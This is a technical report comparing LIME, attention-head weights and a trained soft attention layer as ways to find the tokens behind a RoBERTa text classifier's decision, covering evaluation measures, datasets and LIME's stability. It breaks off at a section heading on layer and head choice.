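# LIME, attention heads and trained soft attention compared as ways to find the tokens behind a text classifier's decision

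## The task, the terms and the measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, certain or uncertain. Many classifiers give each sentence one label and no reason for it. For instance, one biology article states that an accepted view of a type of immune cell, the Th17 cell, "may not be correct, as there seems to be further complexity". A classifier trained to detect hedging, the wording writers use to avoid committing to a claim, labels this sentence uncertain. A reader who wants to check the label will ask which words it is based on. A linguist would point to "may" and "seems", but it is harder to find out whether the classifier relied on the same two words.

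This report compares three ways to find the words behind a text classifier's decision. LIME hides words at random, records how the classifier's output changes and fits a simple model to the results. Attention heads are already part of the classifier and compute weights over the words, which a researcher can read directly. A soft attention layer is added to the classifier and trained with it, and its weights serve as scores for the words. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, ran all three on RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, and compared the results with words that human annotators had marked.

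### From sentence labels to token labels

A token is a unit of text that the model processes, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A sentence label applies to the whole sentence, while token labels mark each token as positive (part of the evidence) or negative. Sequence labelling is the task of labelling every token, and it is zero-shot when the model trains only on sentence labels. Each method gives every token a score for how much the decision depends on it, and a threshold converts the scores into labels. Gold tokens are those that human annotators marked as evidence. They are used to check the results and, in some cases, to choose thresholds and heads.

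The most direct way to get token labels is to pay annotators to mark tokens and train a model on those marks. This would usually give better results, and Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, did not expect their sentence-trained model to beat a fully supervised one. Their first argument for it is that marking tokens by hand is slow and expensive, and has to be redone for each new task, subject area and language. Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* that marking tokens in long documents is often prohibitively expensive, while a label for the whole document is much easier to get.

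Writers could also use the labels as feedback. Rei and Søgaard mention a tutoring system that tells language learners which sentences need work; token labels would show learners where in each sentence to look.

Token labels also help to check what a model has learned. Researchers had long judged highlighted attention weights by eye on a handful of examples. With gold tokens, they can count hits and misses over thousands of sentences. The comparison may expose a classifier that relies on a crude pattern to predict the right labels, a use that *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes for human-marked tokens in general.

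A learner needs the tokens that are actually wrong, while someone checking a model needs the tokens the model relied on, whether or not they are sensible.

### What the model computes

RoBERTa is a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. A tokenizer first splits the text, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare or misspelt ones into pieces called subwords. Annotators mark whole words, so the subword scores must be combined into one score per word. For the soft attention layer, Bujel and colleagues take the maximum. Suppose the learner's misspelling "shutel" splits into three pieces with invented scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The word then gets 0.9, whereas an average would give it 0.5 and obscure the one high-scoring piece. Token-level results on these datasets are therefore results for whole words.

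The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads. For each token *i*, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every token *j* in the sentence. The weights are never negative and they sum to one:

$$\sum_j A_{ij} = 1$$

The head then updates the vector of token *i* by mixing information from all the tokens in these proportions. After several layers, each token has a contextual vector, which describes the token as used in this sentence.

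Two features of this design make it harder to use attention weights to find the tokens behind a decision. Because a head's weights sum to one, they must fall on some tokens even when the sentence contains no hedge. And because the layers mix information, the vector at the position of "may" also holds information about other tokens, so a large weight on that position in an upper layer could reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence.

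Text classifiers usually add a special classification token, which stands for no word, to the start of the text and compute the label from its final vector. Whatever the words contribute to the label must reach that vector through the layers below. The soft attention layer instead builds a sentence vector as a weighted sum of the ordinary tokens' contextual vectors, and the classifier computes the label from that.

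### In what sense the methods are post-hoc

Surveys tend to classify such methods as post-hoc explanation, which means explaining a model after its training is over. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts both LIME and tools for displaying attention in this category. LIME needs a finished classifier that it can run on altered sentences, but it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. Head scores also come from a finished classifier, but the researcher must have access to its internals. Neither method changes the classifier, so its accuracy on sentences stays the same.

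"Post-hoc" is a poor description of the soft attention layer, because the layer is trained with the rest of the network and its weights help produce the label. Only the last step, treating the weights as token labels, is post-hoc. Adding the layer creates a different classifier, whose accuracy on sentences has to be measured again. Training this new classifier therefore can't show how an existing one works.

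*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-explaining" for models whose attention is trained to favour tokens marked by humans. The soft attention layer in the 2021 comparison is similar but more weakly supervised, because it learns its weights from sentence labels only.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose the training articles mentioned Th17 cells mostly in speculative passages. The hedging classifier might then have learned to label any sentence containing "Th17" as uncertain, whatever its verbs. A method that highlights "may" and "seems" would agree perfectly with the linguists but misdescribe the classifier, and one that correctly highlights "Th17" would fail the linguists' test.

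Plausibility is how well the highlighted tokens agree with the gold tokens. Faithfulness is how well they agree with whatever influenced the model's output. In the example, "may" and "seems" are plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting "Th17", which is faithful but implausible, is more useful to someone auditing the classifier because it reveals a fault.

The same gap exists when experts do the highlighting. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) examines passages that specialists picked out of medical reports as evidence of where a cancer began. The study assumes these passages are plausible because specialists chose them, and separately tests whether a model makes the same prediction from the passages alone as from the full report.

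A poor plausibility score is also ambiguous. Palikhe and colleagues relay the point that an explanation may look unreasonable because the model handles the text badly or because the method misrepresents a good model.

Bujel and colleagues state in both 2021 and 2023 that they measure plausibility, so their figures can show only how well a method finds the words a human would mark. Testing faithfulness requires interventions, such as deleting the highlighted tokens and rerunning the classifier, which need no human marks.

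Human "gold" marks are also not fully reliable, because annotators disagree about which tokens count as evidence. Muscato and colleagues report their agreement on two hate speech datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha for the choice of tokens was 0.49 on about 20,000 English posts and 0.62 on about 7,000 Brazilian comments. Hedging and grammar are less subjective than hate speech, but annotators disagree about them too.

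### Measuring agreement with the gold tokens

Once a threshold has turned scores into labels, three standard measures apply. Precision is the share of the highlighted tokens that are gold. Recall is the share of the gold tokens that the method highlighted. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a high F1 requires both to be high. Researchers working on grammatical errors often report F0.5 instead, which favours precision, because learners need accurate feedback more than complete feedback. Rei and Søgaard preferred F1 because they were measuring the accuracy of the labels rather than users' experience, and the 2021 comparison also uses F1.

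An F1 score means little without the base rate, the share of all tokens that are gold. A method that highlights tokens at random has, on average, a precision equal to the base rate. A method that highlights every token has the same precision and perfect recall, so if 15% of tokens are gold, its F1 is about 26%.

F1 also depends on the threshold, so a method can rank the tokens very well and still get a bad F1 if the threshold is badly chosen. Mean average precision, or MAP, depends only on the order. The definition comes from research on search engines, and the Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives it in textbook form. When items are ranked by score, the average precision of the ranking is the mean of the precision values at each position where a relevant item appears. MAP is the mean of average precision over many rankings, each with equal weight. Here a ranking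 is the tokens of one sentence, and the relevant items are the gold tokens.

Take the invented sentence "The drug probably seems safe", with "probably" and "seems" as gold tokens, and suppose a method produces these scores:

| Rank | Token | Score | Gold? | Precision down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seems | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | drug | 0.6 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | probably | 0.4 | yes | 2/3 |
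| 4 | safe | 0.2 | no | 2/4 |
| 5 | The | 0.1 | no | 2/5 |

The gold tokens rank first and third, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 highlights "seems" and "drug", which gives a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5 each. A threshold of 0.3 also highlights "probably", which raises precision to 2/3, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.8. The average precision is the same at both thresholds.

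In short sentences, even bad rankings have an average precision well above zero. If both gold tokens were at the bottom of this list, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 2, or about 0.33. The mean over all possible orders of the five tokens is 0.59.

Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates. Palikhe and colleagues describe a different measure that is also called "MAP", a faithfulness test that compares the rankings of the same tokens before and after a change to the input and doesn't use gold tokens.

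### The three test sets

The 2021 comparison uses one dataset of hedges and two of grammatical errors. In all three, a sentence is positive exactly when it contains at least one gold token. The gold tokens therefore determine the correct sentence label, but the classifier may base its decision on other tokens.

**CoNLL 2010** comes from a competition at the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes it. The part used here consists of sentences from biology papers, 14,541 for training and 5,003 for testing, and 790 of the test sentences are uncertain. The gold tokens are hedge cues: auxiliaries such as "might", verbs such as "suggest", adverbs and adjectives such as "likely", and conjunctions such as "either … or", whose two halves can be far apart. Annotators marked the smallest unit that expresses the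 hedge, which can be a phrase such as "raises the question of", where neither "raises" nor "question" is speculative alone. Two linguists worked independently, and a chief annotator settled their differences.

**FCE** is named after the First Certificate in English, an exam for upper-intermediate learners. The original collection contains 1,244 exam scripts from 2000 and 2001. Rei and Yannakoudakis (2016), in *Compositional Sequence Labeling Models for Error Detection in Learner Writing*, converted its error annotations into token labels, with 30,953 sentences for training and development and 2,720 for testing. Every token inside a marked error is labelled incorrect. A missing word has no token to label, so the next token gets the label instead. In "I went to cinema", the gold token would be "cinema", even though that word is correct. Cambridge University Press & Assessment released *CLC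 FCE Dataset, version 1.1* in 2026 with the candidates' text unchanged, and asks researchers not to expose the data to commercial language models that might train on it.

**BEA 2019** comes from a grammar correction competition described in *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019). It has 34,308 training sentences, all by learners who submitted texts to the website Write & Improve. The labels of the official test set are not public, so Bujel and colleagues tested on the 4,384 development sentences. Of these, 998 are by British and American undergraduates writing in their native language, a group absent from the training data. Punctuation accounts for 19% of the corrections in the development set, compared with 10% in FCE.

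Hedge cues are much easier to find than errors, since a fairly short list of words covers most of them, whereas almost any word can be an error in the wrong context. Rei and Søgaard trained a tagger directly on token labels, and it reached an F1 of 79% on CoNLL 2010 but only 35% on FCE. Humans also disagree about errors. Rei and Yannakoudakis report that two annotators of another set of learner essays marked 2,992 and 4,199 tokens, with 1,800 in common. Treating one annotator's marks as gold for the other's gives an F1 of 50%.

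The base rates differ even more than the difficulty does. The base rates and the scores for random highlighting in the table come from Bujel and colleagues' random baseline, which highlights about half of all tokens. The column for highlighting everything is calculated from the base rate.

| Test set | Gold tokens | Base rate | F1, random half | F1, every token | MAP, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
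| CoNLL 2010 | hedge cues | 0.83% | 1.63% | 1.6% | 14.15% |
| FCE | grammatical errors | 15.11% | 23.19% | 26.3% | 33.95% |
| BEA 2019 | grammatical errors | 10.05% | 16.73% | 18.3% | 27.01% |

An F1 of 25% would thus be a real achievement on CoNLL 2010 and slightly worse than highlighting everything on FCE.

The MAP in the last column presumably covers only sentences that contain gold tokens, because average precision is undefined for the rest. This would explain why a random order scores 14% even though fewer than one token in a hundred is gold. In a sentence of 25 tokens with a single hedge cue, a random order has an expected average precision of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/25) / 25, or about 15%. If this reading is right, MAP leaves out every false alarm in a sentence with no hedge or error. The F1 figures do include those sentences, which make up 84% of the CoNLL 2010 test set.

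## Scoring tokens with LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. In one of its examples, two classifiers sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The one with the higher test accuracy is much worse, which becomes obvious once LIME lists the words behind its predictions.

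LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any classifier, and local, meaning that it describes the classifier's behaviour near one particular text. A neural network is too complicated to summarise as a whole, but a linear model with one weight per word may approximate it fairly well for small changes to one sentence, and LIME uses those weights as the token scores.

The text classifier in the newsgroup example treated a post as an unordered collection of words, so a post with a word removed was still a normal input. RoBERTa reads whole sentences in order, so a sentence with missing words is a strange input for it. This causes some of LIME's difficulties with transformers.

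### The procedure

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the default LIME algorithm for a text with $d$ distinct words.

1. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, with every value equally likely. This is how many words to hide.
2. Draw $s$ of the distinct words at random and hide them. Describe the resulting copy by a vector $z$ with a 1 for every word kept and a 0 for every word hidden.
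3. Run the classifier on the copy and record $y$, the probability it gives to the label in question.
4. Give the copy a weight $\pi$, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies, then fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from $z$, counting each copy according to its weight.
6. Read each word's coefficient in the linear model as its score.

On average a copy hides slightly more than half of the words, and one copy in $d$ hides all of them.

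The weight in step 4 comes from the cosine distance between $z$ and a vector of ones, which stands for the complete text. This works out as

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the bandwidth. With a small bandwidth, only copies with few hidden words count, while a very large bandwidth makes all copies count equally. The default is 0.25. (The software multiplies distances by 100, so the official documentation of LIME gives the default as 25.) In a text of ten distinct words, a copy with one hidden word then has a weight of 0.98, a copy with five has 0.50 and a copy with nine has 0.02. The weight depends only on how many words are missing. A copy without "may" is exactly as close to the original as a copy without "the", even if the first means something quite different.

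Step 5 is a weighted ridge regression. It finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\left(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The first part measures how badly the linear model predicts the classifier's outputs on the $n$ copies. The second part is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. By default $\lambda$ is 1, and Mardaoui and Garreau show that the penalty is then negligible with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, so the fit is practically weighted least squares.

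The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the presence of word $j$ raises the probability of the label while the other words stay the same. Unlike an attention weight, it can be negative, which indicates that the word makes the label less likely.

The LIME software returns at most ten words by default because it is meant to show a person a short list, so anyone who wants to label every token needs to request more. It also returns $R^2$, which measures how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs. A low value is a warning because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a classifier that is highly non-linear even close to the text may have no faithful linear explanation.

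### What changes for a transformer

By default, LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so four instances of "the" share one score. The documentation recommends turning this setting off if the classifier uses word order. LIME then scores each position separately and replaces hidden words with a placeholder so that the remaining words don't move. The default placeholder is "UNKWORDZ", which has no meaning for RoBERTa.

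Bujel and colleagues instead used RoBERTa's mask token and 5,000 copies of each sentence. RoBERTa's pretraining used the same token to hide words, which the model was trained to predict from their context. The ferret software library for explaining transformers also scores each position separately.

In the sentence about Th17 cells, LIME gave the hedge cue "may" a score of 0.54, far above any other word. The other hedge cue, "seems", scored 0.12, slightly below "to" at 0.15. The word "not" scored 0.09, and most other words scored 0.06 or less. The word "of" scored 0.00 in one place and 0.02 in others, so LIME scores each occurrence of a word separately.

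The choice of placeholder affects the scores. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed LIME mathematically on a classifier with a single attention layer, using an "unknown word" token as the placeholder. They found that a word's score is close to zero whenever the placeholder contributes about as much to the output as the word it replaces. A LIME score therefore measures a word's contribution relative to its placeholder's. If the placeholder is a mask token and the classifier reacts strongly to it, that reaction becomes part of every score.

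### Why redundant evidence lowers every score

The word "seems" gets a low score even though "there seems to be further complexity" would be a hedge on its own. This is because the sentence also contains "may", and LIME divides the credit when several words can each support the label.

Take the invented sentence "The new drug may help some patients, which seems promising". It has ten distinct words. Suppose the classifier follows a simple rule and outputs a probability of 1 or 0. The formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau give the exact scores that LIME would approach with unlimited copies:

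| Rule for the label "uncertain" | Each cue, very wide bandwidth | Every other word, very wide bandwidth | Each cue, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" is present | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "may" or "seems" is present | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| at least one of three cues is present | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| "may" and "seems" are both present | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.65 |

Under the first rule, hiding "may" always changes the output from 1 to 0, so its score is 1. Under the second, hiding "may" changes the output only in copies that also hide "seems". With a very wide bandwidth, all copies count equally, and 55% of them hide "seems". The effect of "may" is therefore 1 in about half of the copies and 0 in the rest, and both "may" and "seems" score 0.51. A third cue reduces the scores further, because hiding one cue then changes the output only in copies that also hide the other two.

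The default bandwidth makes this worse because it gives more weight to copies with few hidden words, which usually still contain the other cue. With three interchangeable cues, each gets a score of only 0.14, even though the label depends only on these cues.

LIME measures how much a word changes the output on average over the copies, and these scores are correct by that measure. But someone who wants to know which words support the label would want all three cues to score highly. The cues still rank above every other word in the sentence, but it is hard to choose one threshold for all sentences, because a word that would score 1.00 as the only cue in one sentence may score 0.14 in another.

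LIME's linear model also can't express whether either cue is enough or both are necessary, because it has only one number per word. In the last row, where the bandwidth is very wide, the scores are nearly the same when either cue is enough (0.51) and when both are necessary (0.49), so a user who saw only the scores couldn't tell the two rules apart. At the default bandwidth the scores differ more (0.35 and 0.65), but 0.65 could just as well come from a classifier that responds more weakly to each cue.

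Real classifiers do not split the score this evenly. In the Th17 sentence, the two cues scored 0.54 and 0.12. One possible reason is that "may" is enough for RoBERTa on its own, even when LIME has removed many of the other words, while "seems" needs more of its context.

### Convergence and the choice of bandwidth

Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same sentence give different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of copies grows, the scores approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings.

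Their theorem also gives a number of copies that is enough. If the classifier's output never exceeds $M$ in size, the scores are within $\epsilon$ of their limits with probability at least $1-\eta$ when, up to a constant,

$$n \gtrsim \max\left\{M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\; M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The required number of samples grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words in a text multiplies it by 512. It also grows rapidly as the bandwidth $\nu$ shrinks. At the default of $\nu = 0.25$, the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$ alone is about $10^{69}$, which makes the required number of samples impossible to run.

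The theorem gives only a sufficient number, so fewer copies may be enough. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 copies on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. The classifier was a small decision tree that checked whether the review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". The scores clustered around the predicted limits, with high values for those three words and values near zero for the rest. The match was similarly good for a linear classifier on a text of 29 words. For single sentences, 5,000 copies seem adequate, at least when the classifier is simple. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and the experiments are weaker evidence for a transformer, whose output can depend on many combinations of words.

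The limits have a convenient property: they are linear in the classifier. If a classifier's output is the sum of two functions $f$ and $g$, then

$$\beta^{f+g}=\beta^f+\beta^g$$

The second row of the table follows from this property. The rule "may or seems" equals the presence of "may", plus the presence of "seems", minus the presence of both, so the score of "may" is 1 + 0 − 0.49, or 0.51. The property also means that the explanation of an average of several classifiers is the average of their explanations. This holds for the probabilities that LIME uses, but not for the final yes-or-no labels.

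For long texts and wide bandwidths, Lopardo and colleagues give a compact formula for the limits:

$$\beta_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ kept}]\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}]$ is the classifier's average output over copies that keep word $j$. A word scores highly if copies that keep it have a higher average output than copies that keep a typical word. Redundant cues also affect this score. In the ten-word example, copies that keep the neutral word "drug" have an average output of 0.59 if "may" is the only cue and 0.80 if "seems" is also sufficient. Copies that keep "may" have an output of 1 in both cases, so the second cue cuts the margin of "may" over "drug" by about half, from 0.41 to 0.20.

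Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The documentation of eli5, another library with its own version of LIME, has a similar warning that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. Sampling more copies of the text can't fix this, because the values that the scores converge to also change with the bandwidth. Anyone who reports that a word counted for or against a label should check that the sign stays the same when the bandwidth changes.

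### How much the scores vary between runs

*Green LIME* (2025) calls instability across runs the most frequent criticism of LIME in the literature, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, identifies the random sampling as a major cause. Ribeiro and colleagues, in contrast, had described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how stable LIME's explanations are for text. They used three transformer classifiers, including RoBERTa, and three datasets: tweets averaging 11 tokens, descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29 and film reviews averaging 230. First they varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 copies. The average similarity was 82.0% for the tweets, 84.0% for the symptoms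 and 71.5% for the reviews. Most of the variation came from the smaller numbers of copies, and adding more copies helped less as the number grew. They also criticise an earlier study for using 500 copies, which makes LIME look much less stable than it is at its default settings.

Next they reran LIME on unchanged texts. On RoBERTa, a second run kept 93% of the top two words for the tweets, 76% of the top three for the symptoms and 82% of the top five for the film reviews. These runs used between 1,500 and 4,500 copies to save time. They used eli5, which by default weights each copy by its cosine similarity instead of the formula above, so the percentages may differ with the original package.

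Finally, Burger and colleagues deliberately tried to change the explanations. Their algorithm replaces a few unimportant words with near-synonyms, keeps the top words and requires the classifier to predict the same label. In one medical text, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The word "joint", from the patient's "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh, although the predicted diagnosis stayed the same. On RoBERTa, the share of top words that remained after the attack was 78% for the tweets, 67% for the symptoms and 72% for the reviews. These figures are only 9 to 15 percentage points below those from rerunning LIME on the unchanged text, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording would have occurred without any rewording. The attack also changes the classifier's input, so some of the change in the rankings could reflect a real change in how the classifier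 reached its label.

A follow-up, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025), found that such figures depend heavily on how one compares two rankings. In one example, the same pair of explanations has a similarity of 0.10 by one measure and 0.90 by another. The paper counted an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity below 50%. On the symptom descriptions, 98% of attacks succeeded by the Jaccard index, which compares the two sets of words, but only 2% succeeded by a version that takes the words' weights into account. Some measures lower the similarity whenever words with tiny scores change order, although such changes hardly matter to a user. The paper concludes that earlier work may have exaggerated LIME's instability.

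This noise is probably a minor problem for the comparison on RoBERTa, because each text is a single sentence with 5,000 copies and the results are averaged over thousands of sentences. Random errors would lower LIME's agreement with the gold tokens somewhat, but a clear cue such as "may" (0.54) should rank first in every run. Small differences are less reliable, and the order of "to" (0.15) and "seems" (0.12) could plausibly reverse in another run.

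Many variants of LIME try to reduce the noise. *Green LIME* chooses the copies with methods from the statistical design of experiments, to learn more from each run of the classifier. Other variants focus on copies near the boundary between two labels. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, warns that improvements tend to conflict, because more efficient sampling can reduce stability and a tighter focus on the original text can reduce efficiency.

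Newer software doesn't always keep the original defaults. Interpreto uses 100 copies and a perturbation probability of 0.5. If each word has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, nearly all copies of a 25-word sentence lose around half their words. Copies missing only one or two words almost never occur, whereas the original scheme produces them 8% of the time. "LIME scores" in two papers may therefore come from quite different procedures.

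### Masked sentences as unfamiliar inputs

More copies and better sampling don't help if the classifier's outputs on the copies are unreliable. RoBERTa learned to detect hedges from complete sentences, but LIME fits its scores to RoBERTa's outputs on sentences with about half of the words masked. RoBERTa also saw masks during pretraining, but far fewer per sentence.

Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which LIME may cut down to "movie bad". Training doesn't determine how a classifier should respond to such a fragment, so its output may change more because the text is broken than because those particular words are missing. LIME's weights reduce this problem somewhat, since badly damaged copies count for less. But with the default bandwidth, a copy missing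 half its words still has half the weight of an intact one.

To solve this, Mihaila and colleagues have a large language model fill the gaps so that every copy is a fluent sentence. The model must leave the unhidden words unchanged. It chooses replacements that should preserve the label in half of the copies and reverse it in the other half. They use only 20 copies per text, generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and test the method on BERT-base, an older relative of RoBERTa.

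They use ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen gold token scores higher than a randomly chosen other token. Chance is 0.5. On 50 film review sentences, their method scored 0.681, 34% higher than LIME, which implies that LIME scored about 0.51.

Fluent copies remove the problem of strange inputs, but they can make the scores depend on the language model as well as the classifier. The method deliberately hides words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model then generates text meant to reverse the label. The scores can therefore reflect which words the language model associates with the label. That would raise plausibility, which is what the test measured, whether or not the classifier relies on the same words.

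The problem is worse for models that generate text, because the output to explain is a passage instead of a label. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that hiding single tokens corrupts the syntax of these passages too badly, and has LIME hide whole sentences. The copies are more natural, but LIME can no longer identify individual words. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) still masks tokens, but with a sampling scheme that needs fewer copies. It also uses a smaller open model to measure how masking the prompt changes the probabilities of the text that a large model wrote. The scores describe the smaller model, and they are informative about the large one only if both depend on the prompt in similar ways.

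### Why grammatical errors are harder than hedges

LIME is much better at finding hedge cues than grammatical errors. The reasons below are inferred from the nature of the two tasks, and no experiment has isolated them.

LIME can miss the word that caused a grammatical error, because masking a word can easily make a sentence look ungrammatical. In a learner's sentence "We took the shutel to the hotel", masking "shutel" removes the spelling mistake but leaves a gap after "the". If the classifier treats the gap as another mistake, its output stays high and LIME doesn't attribute the prediction to "shutel". This problem is less likely when the classifier detects hedges, because masking a word rarely creates one. Without "may", a sentence will normally look certain, so the output drops and LIME attributes the prediction to "may".

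Learners' sentences also often contain several errors, and one is enough to make a sentence incorrect. Hiding one of several errors therefore leaves the label unchanged, as with the interchangeable cues in the table above.

A third difficulty is that many errors are conflicts between words. In "She have left", hiding either "She" or "have" removes the conflict, since "They have left" and "She has left" are both correct. LIME may therefore give high scores to both words, while an annotator who corrects "have" to "has" marks only "have".

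Bujel and colleagues print the scores for a long FCE sentence with several errors, including "shutel" and "efect". LIME gave every word a score of 0.00. The zeros mean that the classifier's output hardly changed whichever words LIME hid, as one would expect if the classifier judged nearly all of the masked copies to be incorrect too. Redundancy alone probably doesn't explain the zeros, because by the formulas used for the table, even five interchangeable cues in a ten-word sentence would score 0.03 each at the default bandwidth.

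The closest thing to a test is in *LIME-LLM*, where Mihaila and colleagues had two annotators mark the words responsible in 50 unacceptable sentences from CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists judged acceptable or unacceptable. Their method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.598, which they report as 135% better than LIME. That implies LIME scored about 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it usually ranked the faulty words below the others.

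Unreliable outputs on masked sentences would push the score towards 0.5, but it is hard to see why they would push it so far below. Another possible cause is that LIME explains class 1 by default, which in CoLA is "acceptable". If the baseline used that class, the words that made a sentence unacceptable would get the lowest scores, and the correct figure would be nearer 0.75. The same mistake would produce a result near chance, like the 0.51 above, on film reviews that are half positive and half negative. Mihaila and colleagues also give the default kernel width as 0.75, while the documentation for text gives 25. The test can't show whether masking prevents LIME from finding grammatical errors until someone repeats it with the class and kernel width checked.

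## Scoring tokens with attention heads

LIME needs thousands of runs on altered copies of a sentence, whereas attention weights come from a single run on the original. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each of these 144 heads computes a weight for every pair of tokens. A sentence of 25 tokens therefore has 90,000 weights, and the difficulty is reducing them to 25 scores, one per token.

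### One head, one score per token

A head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight with which token $i$ reads from token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up the value vectors of all the tokens, weighted by these proportions. Row $i$ of the matrix shows how much information token $i$ gets from each token, and column $j$ shows how much each token gets from token $j$.

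Bujel and colleagues score a token by averaging its column, which gives the average attention it receives:

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{ij}$$

Here is an invented head for the sentence "It may rain", with the classification token in front:

| Reading token | classification token | It | may | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classification token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| It | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
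| may | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| rain | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Column average** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The word "may" gets the highest score, 0.55. Every row sums to one, so the averages do too.

### All tokens or only the classification token

Another option is to use only the first row, which contains the attention weights from the classification token to each token. In the example, "rain" then ranks first, with a score of 0.6.

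The argument for using the classification token's row of attention weights is that the classifier computes the label from that token's final vector. This argument is very strong in the last layer, where the other rows can't affect the label because they only update vectors that the classifier never uses. It is weaker in lower layers, because the classification token later reads from the vectors that the other rows update, so those rows can affect the label.

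Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) compared the two options in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, using BERT classifiers for film review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News). They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, masked the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. A higher number in the table means a larger fall and therefore better token scores.

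| Source of the scores | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention among the words | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same, weighted by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The classification token's attention gave better scores than "attention among the words" on all three datasets. The latter differs slightly from the column average because it also counts the attention from a word to the others. Both did much worse than SHAP, which, like LIME, scores words by hiding them.

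Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient removed most of that gap. The gradient measures how much the classifier's output would change if the weight grew slightly, so the product is high only if the weight is large and the output is sensitive to it. This requires a backward pass in addition to the normal forward pass.

The choice of row may matter less in the last layer. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) found that the rows of different tokens become nearly alike in BERT's last layer. If all rows were identical, the column average would equal the classification token's row.

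### Which layers and which heads

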